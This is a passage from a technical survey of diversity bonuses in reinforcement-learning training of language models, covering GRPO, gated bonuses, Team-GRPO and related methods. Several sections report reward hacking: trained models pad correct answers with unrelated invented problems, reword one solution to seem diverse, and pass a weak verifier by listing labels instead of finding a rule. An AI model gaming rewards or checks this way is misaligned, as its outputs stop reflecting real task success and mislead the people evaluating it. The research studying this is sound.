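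DIVER's proof fails at the last token. It assumes that shaping lowers the future value of every state by λ times the state's diversity, which would give a finished response o a future value of −λd(o). That value is actually zero, because no reward remains once the response is finished. The proof works only if training deducts λd(o) at the end, which DIVER doesn't do.

If DIVER did make this deduction, every response would receive a total bonus of zero, however diverse it was, and the bonus would have no effect because GRPO uses only the total. More generally, a bonus that satisfies the classical condition adds the same amount to every response to a question, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group average. Shaping can still help methods that learn from the reward at each step, such as the Q-learning that Müller and Kudenko analyze.

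DIVER's actual protection is that it gives the bonus only to correct responses, so a wrong response can't gain from being different. Because the bonus has a small weight and a cap, the highest-scoring response would still be correct even if every response could earn it. But accuracy fell in the runs that gave the bonus to wrong responses too. Even a valid theorem about the best policy would not have ruled this out, because it wouldn't show that training reaches that policy. Hu, Zhang and colleagues give this risk as their reason for limiting the bonus to correct responses.

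### Separating the metric from the payment rule

These studies differ in their models, tasks and weights as well as their metrics, so they can't show how much each kind of failure depends on the metric. A direct test would be to train the same model several times on the same problems, letting every response earn the bonus and changing only the metric.

Judging by how the bonuses are calculated, one based on word overlap should encourage length and repetition, while the one based on formulas should encourage irrelevant equations but not repeated ones. A bonus based on prediction error on averaged vectors should encourage strange text of ordinary length. One based on counts of final answers should encourage unusual answers, unless the update excludes the answer itself, as in Song and colleagues' method.

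Some metrics may be harder to exploit with nonsense. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards reasoning that makes the answer more predictable. The bonus grows with how much the reasoning lowers the average surprise of the answer's tokens. Random text should rarely earn much, because it doesn't make the answer more likely. *Guided-RLVR* still gives the bonus only to correct responses on mathematics problems. Including this metric in the comparison would show whether it reduces the need for that restriction.

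The test would also need a control that shuffles the bonuses among the responses in each group. When every response is wrong, GRPO turns tiny differences in the bonus into large advantages, so shuffled bonuses might destabilize training too. If they did, part of the damage would come from noise rather than from the model learning to exploit the metric. Repeating the runs with the bonus added after standardization would show how much of the damage comes from GRPO's amplification of small differences.

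## What models do when only correct responses can earn the bonus

The usual way to avoid rewarding nonsense is a gate, which gives the bonus only to responses that pass a test. In mathematics, the test is normally whether the answer is correct. DIVER's accuracy fell without a gate but not with one. However, a model can still earn a gated bonus without finding a new way to solve anything, and it can't earn the bonus on problems it never solves.

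### What a gate guarantees

The most common design multiplies the bonus by an indicator of correctness, often with a cap c on its size:

$$R_i = r_i + \lambda\,\min(b_i, c)\,\mathbf{1}[r_i = 1]$$

If r is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and b is never negative, then every correct response gets at least 1 and every wrong one gets 0. A wrong response therefore can't outscore a correct one, however large λ is. GRPO's standardization preserves that order.

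DARLING multiplies quality by diversity instead. When quality is either 1 or 0, wrong responses still get nothing, but a correct response gets only its diversity score, with no fixed reward for being right. When a reward model scores quality on a scale, a worse response can outscore a better one. For example, a mediocre answer with a quality of 0.5 and a diversity of 1 gets 0.5, while a good one with a quality of 0.9 and a diversity of 1/3 gets 0.3. For open-ended tasks, MoDA's quality threshold comes closer to limiting the bonus to good responses.

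Maniparambil and colleagues standardize novelty among the correct responses only. Their score can be negative, so the guarantee that correct responses earn more than incorrect ones depends on the score's limits. With scores between −2 and 2 and a weight of 0.1, correct responses get rewards between 0.8 and 1.2. Standardizing also enlarges small differences. If only two responses are correct, their scores are −1 and +1 even when their novelty is almost the same.

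Several methods, including DIVER, also lower λ as training goes on, so that correctness matters more toward the end.

Correct responses are guaranteed to earn more than wrong ones, but training can still make some of them less likely. Suppose λ is 2 and three of four responses are correct, with diversities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 2.8 and 0, and the advantages are about −0.10, −0.10, +1.51 and −1.31. Training makes the two less diverse correct responses less likely because their rewards are below the average of 1.3. The guarantee also doesn't cover abilities that the correctness check doesn't test, and some of these declined under Punjwani and Goldblum's gated bonus.

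A gate is also unreliable if models can pass its check without solving the task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, asked models for a rule that explains which trains go east. Some models just listed the eastbound trains, which passed a check based only on the labels. Training with that check encouraged such shortcuts, while training with a stricter check, which renamed the trains before applying the rule, did not. These experiments had no diversity bonus, but one gated on the weaker check would have rewarded varied versions of the same shortcut.

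### Three ways to reward variety among correct responses

*DSDR* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the indicator design. Its bonus averages two numbers between 0 and 1: a response's average embedding distance from the rest of its group, and a DIVER-style measure of unique formulas. It caps the result and gives it a small weight, λ = 0.001.

DSDR also raises token entropy along correct responses, and most strongly along the most distinctive ones. The share of this entropy term that goes to correct response i is

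$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\tau b_i)}{\sum_{j\,\text{correct}} \exp(\tau b_j)}$$

With τ = 5, a correct response with a diversity of 0.5 gets 7.4 times the share of one with a diversity of 0.1. The idea is that varying an unusual solution is more likely to produce something new than varying a common one.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent, over 16 attempts per problem.

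| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.0 | 29.7 | 39.6 |
| DAPO | 22.5 | 32.1 | 40.2 |
| DSDR | 25.6 | 36.8 | 46.8 |
| DSDR without the diversity reward | not tested | 31.4 | 43.8 |
| DSDR without the entropy term | not tested | 34.9 | 41.2 |

The diversity reward accounts for only part of the Qwen3 models' large gains. Without the entropy term, DSDR's lead over DAPO falls to 2.8 points on the smaller model and 1.0 on the larger.

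Response length may also have played a part. On MATH-500, Qwen3-1.7B scored 65.4% after DSDR training with a limit of 8,192 tokens. It scored 86.0% after training with ExTra's novelty bonus, in tests that allowed 31,744 tokens. If the shorter limit cut off many responses, a method that taught the model to finish sooner could raise its score without improving its reasoning.

Wan and colleagues prove that a small enough entropy weight can't make a less accurate policy optimal. The proof assumes a gap between the best possible accuracy and the next best. A language model can usually shift a little probability to a wrong answer and lose only a tiny amount of accuracy, so in practice there may be no gap.

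Gai and colleagues treat correct and wrong responses in opposite ways. Their method, differential smoothing, changes the advantages after GRPO has standardized the rewards:

$$A_i' = \begin{cases} A_i + \gamma_p\, s_i & \text{if response } i \text{ is correct} \\ A_i - \gamma_n\, s_i & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here s is the total surprise of the response, −log π, under the policy that produced it. On Countdown, γ_p was 0.03 and γ_n was 0.01, so a correct response with a surprise of 10 gains 0.3, and a wrong one with the same surprise loses 0.1. Both amounts grow with surprise, so the most unusual responses gain the most if they are correct and lose the most if they are wrong.

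The reason for treating them differently is that an entropy bonus on every response helps mainly when problems have many correct solutions, as noted earlier. Measurements on four tasks show the pattern:

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Effect of entropy bonus on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
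| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule.

On mathematics, differential smoothing beat GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points at pass@1 and by 0.5 to 6.7 points at pass@64, depending on the model and benchmark. The full method also did better than versions that changed only the correct or only the wrong responses. A theorem is meant to show that it can match or beat an entropy bonus on both accuracy and diversity. The printed diversity inequality contradicts the paper's definition, in which a lower value means more diversity, but this is probably a misprint.

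Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, build the gate into the definition of entropy. Their effective entropy adds up only the correct responses:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = -\sum_{o} r(o)\,\pi(o)\log\pi(o)$$

Their method, VEPO, adds this to the GRPO objective with a weight β of 0.0001. The term gives each correct response an extra push proportional to s − 1, where s is again the total surprise, and gives wrong responses none. The push is positive for any correct response with a probability below about 37%, which includes practically every long solution, and larger for rarer ones.

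The gate removes the problem QEMPO has when wrong texts greatly outnumber correct ones. With a million wrong texts for every correct one and β = 0.1, the policy that maximizes reward plus ordinary whole-response entropy answers wrongly 98% of the time, while the policy that maximizes reward plus effective entropy never does.

On six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 50.6% accuracy with VEPO, compared with 48.4% with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 61.1%, compared with 58.9%. VEPO also raised pass@32 over GRPO, from 70.1% to 71.6% for the smaller model and from 77.2% to 78.5% for the larger one. An ordinary entropy term barely changed accuracy and slightly lowered pass@32 for both models. VEPO's accuracy gains are modest but more reliable than most in this field, since it beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points in three paired runs for each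 model.

### Padding a correct answer

A gate can reward padding more than exploring. Suppose λ is 0.5, a correct response earns 1 plus λ times its diversity, and a wrong one earns 0. A model's usual method has a diversity of 0.1 and succeeds 90% of the time, so it earns 0.9 × 1.05, or about 0.95, on average. A new method has a diversity of 0.5 but succeeds only 60% of the time, so it earns 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75. If the model uses its usual method and then adds enough unrelated text to reach a diversity of 0.5, it earns 0.9 × 1.25, or about 1.13.

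Chen and colleagues saw padding when they trained DQO on GSM8K with a simple answer check. Asked how many coins Gretchen has, the model gave the correct answer, 110, then posed an unrelated question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and started to solve it. DQO did not restrict its diversity bonus to correct responses, but that restriction would not have helped here, because the answer was correct.

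One attempted fix was to multiply the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt and response embeddings, so that unrelated text would earn less. The model then padded its responses with text that looked related. For example, after correctly working out that Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to 5 hours, it made up a new problem about how long Bobby walks his dog.

Replacing the answer check with a reward model that scored the whole response stopped the padding. Even with the diversity weight at five times its default, pass@1 was 77.7% and pass@10 was 93.3%, compared with 76.8% and 87.9% for GRPO. But even with the reward model, pass@1 fell to 63.5% when the weight was twice its default and the penalty for near-duplicates was much harsher.

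Using a reward model as the gate also removes the guarantee that only correct responses earn the bonus, because it may score a fluent wrong solution above a clumsy correct one. One option would be to keep the answer check as the gate and use a reward model only to reject padded responses. Cutting responses off at the final answer would take less compute, but the model could then add padding before the answer.

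Padding can increase the bonus for a correct response even when the bonus doesn't compare responses. The weight VEPO gives a correct response depends on its total surprise, which grows with length. At an average surprise of 0.3 per token, a correct response of 1,000 tokens gets a weight of 299, and one of 2,000 tokens gets a weight of 599. Fu and colleagues note that dividing by length would define a different objective. As written, the formula for differential smoothing also favors longer correct responses, whereas DSDR's entropy term averages over tokens to avoid this.

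### Rewording one solution

A model can also earn the bonus by presenting the same method differently. To illustrate how varied DSDR's outputs are, Wan and colleagues show two solutions to a problem about a four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits changes to 1. The solutions differ more in layout than in mathematics, although Wan and colleagues describe the reasoning as distinct. Both solutions write down the same four divisibility conditions, simplify them modulo 7, find that the first two digits are 5 and 6, and choose between 5624 and 5694.

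Effective entropy counts two wordings of the same proof as different solutions. Even in theory, this favors methods that can be worded in more ways, because the ideal policy gives every correct text the same probability. If one method has 1,000 correct wordings and another has 10, that policy uses the second method about 1% of the time.

VEPO seems to have slightly increased the number of methods the model used. Fu and colleagues took the 441 MATH-500 problems that the GRPO and VEPO versions of the larger model had each solved at least eight times in 32 attempts. They compared eight correct solutions from each version so that the more accurate one had no advantage. The GRPO model's solutions fell into an average of 2.31 groups per problem, and the VEPO model's into 2.68 (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.24 to 0.50).

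An embedding model grouped the solutions, using a threshold the team set from human judgments of whether two solutions shared a strategy. On separate test pairs, its precision was 88% and its recall 84%. The result is better evidence than a rise in pass@k, and VEPO was not trained to score well under this grouping method. However, if VEPO also varied its wording more, the embedding model might have put some rewordings of the same approach in separate groups. Lee and colleagues found no increase in approaches after training with DIVER's gated bonus, so it would be useful to have human annotators count VEPO's approaches.

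The choice of diversity measure can reduce the problem. In ExTra, Hu and colleagues used the same gate to compare novelty in four-word sequences with novelty in embeddings. Average pass@1 was similar, at 51.0% with word sequences and 52.0% with embeddings, but pass@16 was 68.2% with word sequences and 73.2% with embeddings. Rewarding new wording alone seems to have added little to the range of problems the model could solve.

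### When every response is correct

Suppose all four responses in a group are correct, with diversities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. If the method adds the bonus before standardization, the advantages match those in the earlier example with Tuyls and colleagues' elliptical bonus:

$$\frac{\lambda(0.1-0.2)}{0.173\,\lambda} \approx -0.58 \quad\text{(three times)}, \qquad \frac{\lambda(0.5-0.2)}{0.173\,\lambda} \approx +1.73$$

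As in groups with no correct response, λ cancels, so any value above zero gives the same result. Training pushes three correct responses down and one up as strongly as if those three had been wrong. The push would be equally strong if the fourth response had a diversity of 0.101 instead of 0.5.

In practice, GRPO adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so λ doesn't cancel exactly. With λ = 0.001 and a constant of one millionth, the advantage of +1.73 becomes +1.72. Gradually lowering λ during training therefore has almost no effect in these groups until λ is extremely small. Capping diversity can have a larger effect. If the cap is 0.1, all four diversities count as 0.1 and the advantages are zero.

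Groups like this become common as a model improves. If it solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of K contains both right and wrong responses is

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

With K = 8, all the responses are correct 43% of the time when p is 90%, and 92% of the time when p is 99%.

Wan and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the bonus lets the model keep learning from problems it already solves. Their results offer some support. With λ at 0.001, the bonus has little effect in groups with both correct and incorrect responses. When half the responses are correct, it can change the difference between two correct responses' advantages by at most 0.002. Removing the diversity reward still lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by 5.4 points. If the missing bonus caused that drop, the bonus must have acted almost entirely through all-correct groups. But entropy also rose rapidly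 in the run without the diversity reward, so unstable training may explain part of the drop.

Whether the strong push toward unusual correct responses helps probably depends on what the novelty score measures. The push can keep the model using a rare method, but if a response is unusual only in its variable names, the model learns to prefer those names.

Several methods avoid the cancellation. The table shows the advantages they would give the same four responses with λ = 0.1.

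| What the method does | Three common responses | Unusual response |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the bonus before standardization, as in DSDR | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Subtracts the group average but doesn't divide, as in DARLING | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Adds the bonus after standardization, as in ExTra | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Gives no bonus in all-correct groups, as in Song and colleagues' baseline variants | 0 | 0 |

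Adding the bonus after standardization gives its weight, λ, a clear meaning, and because the bonus is never negative, it can't lower a correct response's advantage. But the weight then has to be chosen carefully. In ExTra, weights of 0.5, 1 and 5 gave average pass@1 scores of 48.2%, 52.0% and 41.6%, and pass@16 scores of 68.2%, 73.2% and 60.9%. The largest weight did worse than plain GRPO on both measures, even though no wrong response could outrank a correct one. DIVER was much less sensitive to its weight, perhaps partly because it adds the bonus before standardization, so the weight cancels out in groups where every response is correct.

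### When no response is correct

A gated bonus does not directly help a model with the problems it most needs to explore. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 99.2% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct response and so earn no bonus. Differential smoothing also discourages exploration on these problems, because its penalty makes the most unusual wrong attempts less likely even when the group has no correct ones.

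If only correct responses can earn the bonus, groups with no correct responses get none. This matters only if the bonus would have helped, and the evidence on that is mixed. IMAGINE and the count bonus from Song and colleagues both improved results while rewarding wrong responses, but the bonus from Tuyls and colleagues was harmful in groups with no correct responses.

Supporters of gated bonuses can reply that habits learned on solved problems carry over to unsolved ones. Suppose a model uses geometry in 5% of its attempts. On an easy problem where both algebra and geometry work, a gated bonus rewards geometry as the rarer correct method and raises its use to 20%. If its use rises equally on a hard problem, where only geometry works and succeeds one time in ten, the model's success rate there increases from 0.5% to 2%. The chance of at least one correct response in a group of eight increases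 from about 4% to 15%, and the ordinary reward can then reinforce the correct responses.

A bonus that only correct responses can earn might also help a model solve training problems it had always failed. Song and colleagues found that when a model's responses become less varied on solved questions, they also become less varied on unsolved ones, and an increase in variety might spread in the same way. Maniparambil and colleagues reported an uncertain gain on olympiad mathematics after training on logic puzzles, which also lends some support to this possibility. Neither result shows that the bonus has this effect.

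The argument is also limited because a gated bonus can preserve a method only if the method solves at least one training problem. If the unsolved problems need an idea that never works on the easier ones, that idea never earns the bonus.

For these groups, ExTra takes a low-entropy opening from a failed attempt and gives it back to the model to continue in a later batch. The checker evaluates the complete solution, but the model is trained only on the newly written part.

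Starting from a chosen opening can help a lot if the opening is good. If an attempt from scratch succeeds 1% of the time and an attempt from the chosen opening succeeds 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 8% to 34%. But the success rate from scratch is the average over all the openings the model might write, so if that rate is zero, none of the model's own openings can lead to success.

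Hu and colleagues tested ExTra's way of choosing openings on 22 difficult problems, selected from those the model had solved at least once in 32 attempts. Their evidence therefore doesn't cover problems the model can't solve on its own, which may require outside help such as the human-written openings in *POPE*.

An experiment could test whether variety learned on problems a model sometimes solves carries over to problems it has failed in hundreds of attempts. Researchers would train the same model on a mixture of both kinds in three separate runs. One run would have no bonus, another would give it only to correct responses, and the third would also give it to wrong responses in groups with no correct ones. All three would use the same diversity measure and number of samples, and the two with a bonus would add it after standardization so that its weight stayed comparable. The main result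 would be how many of the previously unsolved problems each run solved at least once.

If variety carries over, the gated run should solve more of these problems than the run without a bonus, and about as many as the run that also rewards wrong responses. If direct exploration is necessary, only the run that rewards wrong responses should solve more than the run without a bonus.

The test would be most informative on tasks where researchers know which methods work, such as the logic circuits that Abdulsalam and colleagues used. They could then include some unsolved problems whose solution method also works on easier training problems, and some whose method doesn't. A gated bonus should help only with the first kind.

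## Whether the training rule delivers the diversity that is rewarded

A bonus can change a model only through the training rule that turns rewards into updates. In GRPO, that rule compares each response's reward with the average for its group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that this comparison weakens bonuses for differing from the rest of the group. With two responses per prompt, the comparison can cancel such a bonus completely.

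### Why subtracting an average is usually harmless

Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, GRPO gives response k the advantage r_k − r̄, where r̄ is the group's mean reward. The update is then

$$\sum_k (r_k-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_k)$$

where ∇log π(y_k) is the direction in which to move the model's weights to make response y_k more probable.

Subtracting r̄ makes updates less noisy. It doesn't bias them as long as the subtracted amount, called the baseline, is independent of the response it applies to. This holds because probabilities sum to 1, which makes ∇log π average to zero over the model's own responses. *Order-Grad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition that a baseline may depend on the prompt and on other samples, but not on the response whose probability the update is changing.

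The group mean includes r_k itself, but this only shrinks the advantage, since r_k − r̄ equals (K − 1)/K times the difference between r_k and the average of the other rewards. When the reward depends only on correctness, one response can't affect whether another is right, so the average of the other rewards is a valid baseline.

A group diversity bonus violates the condition. A response that differs from the others in its group raises their bonuses as well as its own. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, so by raising the others' bonuses, the response increases the amount subtracted from its own reward.

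### The effect on groupmates

Let own(y) be the average reward that response y receives, taken over the groupmates it might appear with. Let ext(y) be the average total reward that those K − 1 groupmates receive. Gao and colleagues show that the expected update always points in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{own}(y)+\alpha\,\text{ext}(y))\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The value of α is −1/(K − 1) for GRPO, 0 for a rule whose baseline ignores the group, and +1 for the true gradient of the group's average reward.

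To prove this, we fix response y_k and average over everything else. Its own reward averages to own(y_k). The groupmates' total reward averages to ext(y_k), and GRPO subtracts 1/(K − 1) of that total, so α = −1/(K − 1). In the true gradient, the sum of all K rewards multiplies ∇log π(y_k), because changing the probability of y_k affects every reward in the group. That sum averages to own(y_k) + ext(y_k), so α = +1.

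Under GRPO, a response gains by lowering the rewards of other responses in its group as well as by raising its own, which explains the comparison with a tournament.

#### Two good answers

Suppose a group has two responses and the reward is quality times (1 + λD), where D is the average distance from groupmates on a scale from 0 to 1. Both responses have a quality of 0.8, and λ is 2. Each response gets 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 if the two are completely different and 0.8 if they are identical. The two rewards are equal in both cases, so GRPO's advantages are zero and training does not favor two different good answers over the same one twice.

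When the qualities differ, the bonus is actively unhelpful. The first response's advantage is

$$A_1=\tfrac12(q_1-q_2)(1+\lambda d)$$

where d is the distance between the two. With qualities of 0.9 and 0.7, this is +0.1 if the responses match and +0.3 if they are completely different. The bonus speeds up the shift toward the better response most when the alternative is most distinct, and a larger λ makes this worse.

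### How much of the bonus survives

For larger groups, consider a bonus equal to λ times a response's average distance from its groupmates, added to its quality. Suppose a response's distinctiveness adds one unit to its own bonus. It also adds 1/(K − 1) to each of its K − 1 groupmates' bonuses, or one unit in total. The true gradient counts both units, for a weight of 2. GRPO's weight is 1 − 1/(K − 1), so the share it keeps is

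$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

The share is 0 for K = 2, 1/3 for K = 4 and 3/7 for K = 8. It approaches one half as groups grow but never reaches it. A reward that every member of the group shares equally, such as 1 for everyone if anyone is correct, cancels out at every group size, because each response's reward equals the group mean.

How serious this is depends partly on the designer's aim. If the aim is to credit each response only for its own bonus, the correct weight is 1 instead of 2, and GRPO keeps 0, 2/3 and 6/7 of that weight at the same group sizes. Gao and colleagues argue that the methods they examine aim for the full weight of 2, because the papers on those methods evaluate whole sets of responses with measures such as pass@k. Under either aim, training with two responses per group loses the bonus entirely.

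#### When a larger λ repairs it

If the bonus is symmetric, meaning that each pair of responses contributes equally to both members' bonuses, a designer can compensate by multiplying λ by 2(K − 1)/(K − 2). This factor is 3 for K = 4 and 7/3 for K = 8. No multiplier works for K = 2, because the bonus then has no remaining effect to amplify.

Multiplying distance by quality makes the bonus asymmetric. In a pair with qualities of 0.9 and 0.3, the better response gets three times the bonus for the same distance. The true gradient credits both responses with the pair's combined bonus, but GRPO also rewards the better response for its larger share. Raising λ amplifies both the combined credit and this extra reward, so in general no value of λ gives the correct update. A gate that gives the bonus only to correct responses creates the same asymmetry.

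In exact calculations on small sets of possible answers, Gao and colleagues tried many values of λ for a reward that combined graded quality with embedding distance. With the best value, GRPO reached 11% of the achievable objective for groups of size K = 2, 89% for K = 4 and 96% for K = 8. A designer who can use groups of eight and search over λ might therefore lose little.

### Crediting a response for what it adds

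The correction, Team-GRPO, gives each response an advantage based on the whole group's total reward R:

$$A_k = R(\mathcal{G})-\frac{K}{K-1}\,R(\mathcal{G}\setminus\{y_k\})$$

The second term recomputes the rewards as if response k had never been sampled. It doesn't depend on y_k, so it is a valid baseline. The first term gives α = +1. The factor K/(K − 1) compensates for the smaller group, so the advantage equals K times the change in the group's mean reward from including response k.

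For example, take three responses of quality 0.8 with λ = 2, where two are identical and the third is completely different. Their rewards are 1.6, 1.6 and 2.4, which total 5.6, and their GRPO advantages are about −0.27, −0.27 and +0.53. Without the third response, the other two would get 0.8 each, so its Team-GRPO advantage is 5.6 − 1.5 × 1.6 = +3.2. Without one of the identical pair, the other two responses would get 2.4 each, so each of the pair has a Team-GRPO advantage of 5.6 − 1.5 × 4.8 = −1.6. These advantages are six times GRPO's. For a difference in quality with no bonus, the factor would be 1.5, so Team-GRPO makes diversity count four times as much relative to quality as GRPO does.

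If a bonus is built from pairwise distances, recomputing R without one of the responses takes only arithmetic on distances the method already has. Each recomputation requires another call to the judge if a judge scores the whole set. When there are only two responses, removing one leaves nothing to compare the other with, so Team-GRPO estimates the baseline from the remaining response and the rest of the batch.

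The correction also makes updates noisier. In one calculation with groups of four or more, their variance was 1.1 to 2.1 times that of the standard leave-one-out rule. Using more prompts per step reduces noise but not GRPO's bias.

#### Earlier methods with the same idea

Takashiro and colleagues had already found this kind of bias when training on the best of several responses. Their method scores each response by how far it beats the best of the others. A strong response lowers the other responses' scores, so subtracting the average of those scores from its own gives it too much credit. They correct this by recomputing the other responses' scores with the strong response left out.

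DQO is one of two diversity methods that also measure what a response adds. Chen and colleagues show that its log-determinant bonus gives an unbiased update and grows no faster than about log K, which keeps training stable in large groups.

But the bonus has to be used directly as the advantage. If it enters GRPO as a reward in a group of two, both responses get the same amount, however similar or different they are, so subtracting the mean leaves both with an advantage of zero. This problem is smaller in larger groups. A little algebra shows that GRPO then follows the gradient of diversity for groups with one fewer response.

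*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a group's diversity as the average of −log(1 + m), where m is a response's mean similarity to the others. Each response gets a bonus equal to the group's diversity minus the group's diversity without that response. If two of three responses are identical and the third is unrelated, the identical responses get −0.27 each and the third gets +0.42. SetPO adds this bonus after GRPO has subtracted the group mean. Its update agrees with Team-GRPO's when both use the same diversity measure.

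With groups of six, SetPO raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model from 47.2% with GRPO to 52.8%, and from 51.7% with DAPO to 53.8%. In a Countdown experiment, the number of problems with at least two different correct solutions rose from 351 to 415 with groups of seven, and from 321 to 403 with groups of three. These are good results for small groups, but they don't isolate the benefit of the leave-one-out rule, because no experiment adds the same bonus to the reward before centering.

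#### Scoring sets of responses

*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores sets of responses instead of individual ones. It samples N responses, forms subsets of a smaller size n, and scores each subset by multiplying its average correctness by the number of distinct strategies divided by n. A response's advantage is the average score of the subsets that contain it minus the average over all subsets.

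Suppose there are three correct responses, two using algebra and one using geometry, and n is 2. The algebra pair scores 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, and each mixed pair scores 1. The three pairs average 0.83, so each algebra response gets −0.08 and the geometry response gets +0.17.

Orney and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased. They object to leave-one-out estimates because, in their view, these break the principle that members of a set share credit. But both estimates give the same expected update, so the difference is mainly practical. Their method needs more samples than the set size, so it can't run with only two samples, while Team-GRPO can.

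The Poly-EPO experiments also included a version of GRPO with an ordinary bonus based on the same judge's grouping of responses by strategy. With eight responses per prompt, the number of strategies among correct responses rose steadily with Poly-EPO, stayed roughly flat with GRPO plus the bonus, and fell with plain GRPO. On test problems, the untrained model started to overtake both GRPO versions at around k = 32.

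This fits the theory but doesn't test it cleanly, because Poly-EPO changes both the objective and the estimate. The ordinary bonus resembles splitting one unit of credit among the responses that share a strategy. In Gao and colleagues' exact calculations, GRPO handled that kind of reward almost perfectly with eight responses, so the gap may come mostly from the new objective. The judge that counted strategies during training also supplied the reward, and Lee and colleagues found that a model can learn to score well with one judge without using more approaches.

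### Tests of the correction

Gao and colleagues fixed their predictions before each experiment. In the simplest, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model chose among four options with qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reward for each choice was its quality plus a bonus for differing from the other choices in its group. The best policy for that reward chooses the four options about 54%, 29%, 14% and 4% of the time. Team-GRPO reached this policy with groups of two, four and eight. GRPO always chose the highest-quality option with groups of two, and split its choices 88% to 12% between the top two options with groups of four. Tripling λ with groups of four brought GRPO close to the best policy, as predicted.

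#### Matching public opinion

The second experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions and the share of people in each country who gave each answer. The model was asked to answer as a random adult from a given country. The reward for each answer was twice the share of that country's people who gave it, minus the fraction of the other answers in its group that matched it. The policy that maximizes the group's average reward gives each answer exactly as often as that country's people did.

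In a group of two, the penalty for matching applies equally to both responses and cancels, leaving only a reward for choosing the popular answer. If a country splits 60% to 40% between two answers, the theory predicts that GRPO will train the model to give the majority answer 100% of the time with groups of two, 80% with groups of four and 73% with groups of eight. The predicted share does not fall below 70% for any group size.

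The error was the sum of squared differences between the model's answer shares and the country's, on questions not used in training. It was 0.20 before training. With two responses per question, it was 0.49 after GRPO and 0.08 after Team-GRPO. Subtracting a baseline from outside the group, instead of the group mean, gave 0.13. With eight responses, GRPO's error fell to 0.18 and Team-GRPO's stayed at 0.08. Poly-EPO, which scored pairs drawn from larger samples, did about as well as Team-GRPO, as expected if both follow the same gradient.

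#### Open-ended prompts

The third experiment used quality times (1 + 2D) as the reward, where D is based on embedding distance. The table gives results on 400 NoveltyBench prompts, averaged over three runs. Distinct answers are counted out of ten samples, and utility sums the quality of the new answers, with less weight on later ones.

| Training | Distinct answers | Utility | Quality of first response |
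|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

Team-GRPO mainly preserved the variety the model already had, while improving individual answers. When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the model trained with GRPO in groups of two gave 23 in seven of ten samples, while the model trained with Team-GRPO gave six different primes. GRPO improved the first response more, so it is better for someone who will read only one.

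For GRPO with groups of two, raising the bonus weight λ from 0.25 to 1 barely changed the number of distinct answers (3.10 to 3.19), and raising it to 2 lowered the number to 2.65. Team-GRPO also produced more distinct answers than GRPO at both group sizes when a different model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was the judge.

All three experiments used the same 9-billion-parameter model, trained for at most 500 steps, and none involved mathematics. The theorem doesn't depend on the task, but it is still unknown how much the correction would help with mathematical reasoning.

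### Why DARLING still became more diverse

DARLING multiplies quality by diversity to get its reward and then subtracts the group mean, yet its trained model gave slightly more distinct answers than the untrained model. In the experiment above, GRPO training with a similar reward reduced variety. Both used groups of eight.

| | DARLING | GRPO in the tournament study |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 8 | 8 |
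| Reward | quality × D | quality × (1 + 2D) |
| Distance | yes or no, from a classifier | graded, from embeddings |
| Starting model | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 9 billion parameters |
| Responses sampled in training | about 800,000 | 9,600 |
| Distinct answers, before and after | 5.28, 5.49 | 4.33, 3.51 |

With eight responses per group, the bonus is weaker than it should be but still pushes the model toward varied responses. Group size therefore explains why DARLING could work, but not why the two results differ.

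The form of the reward is a more likely cause. In DARLING, a response that matches all its groupmates gets no reward, however good it is, whereas under the other reward it keeps its full quality score. Embedding distances also tend to be small. They averaged about 0.15 by the end of the two-response GRPO runs with λ = 2, so the diversity factor was only about 1.3, out of a theoretical maximum of 3. A repeated answer loses much more reward under DARLING's yes-or-no distance.

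The exact calculations support this explanation. With K = 8 and λ not retuned, GRPO reached 93% of Team-GRPO's objective with a yes-or-no distance and 70% with a graded one. The overlap between DARLING's reward and the test, noted earlier, may also have helped.

The starting model probably matters less. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave 2.95 distinct answers before training and 4.26 after DARLING, so the method doesn't need a starting model that already gives varied answers. Training length doesn't seem to explain the difference either, because DARLING trained on far more responses and so had more opportunity to collapse. But Li and colleagues also included a small penalty for drifting from the original model and updated the weights differently, so step counts alone aren't a fair comparison.

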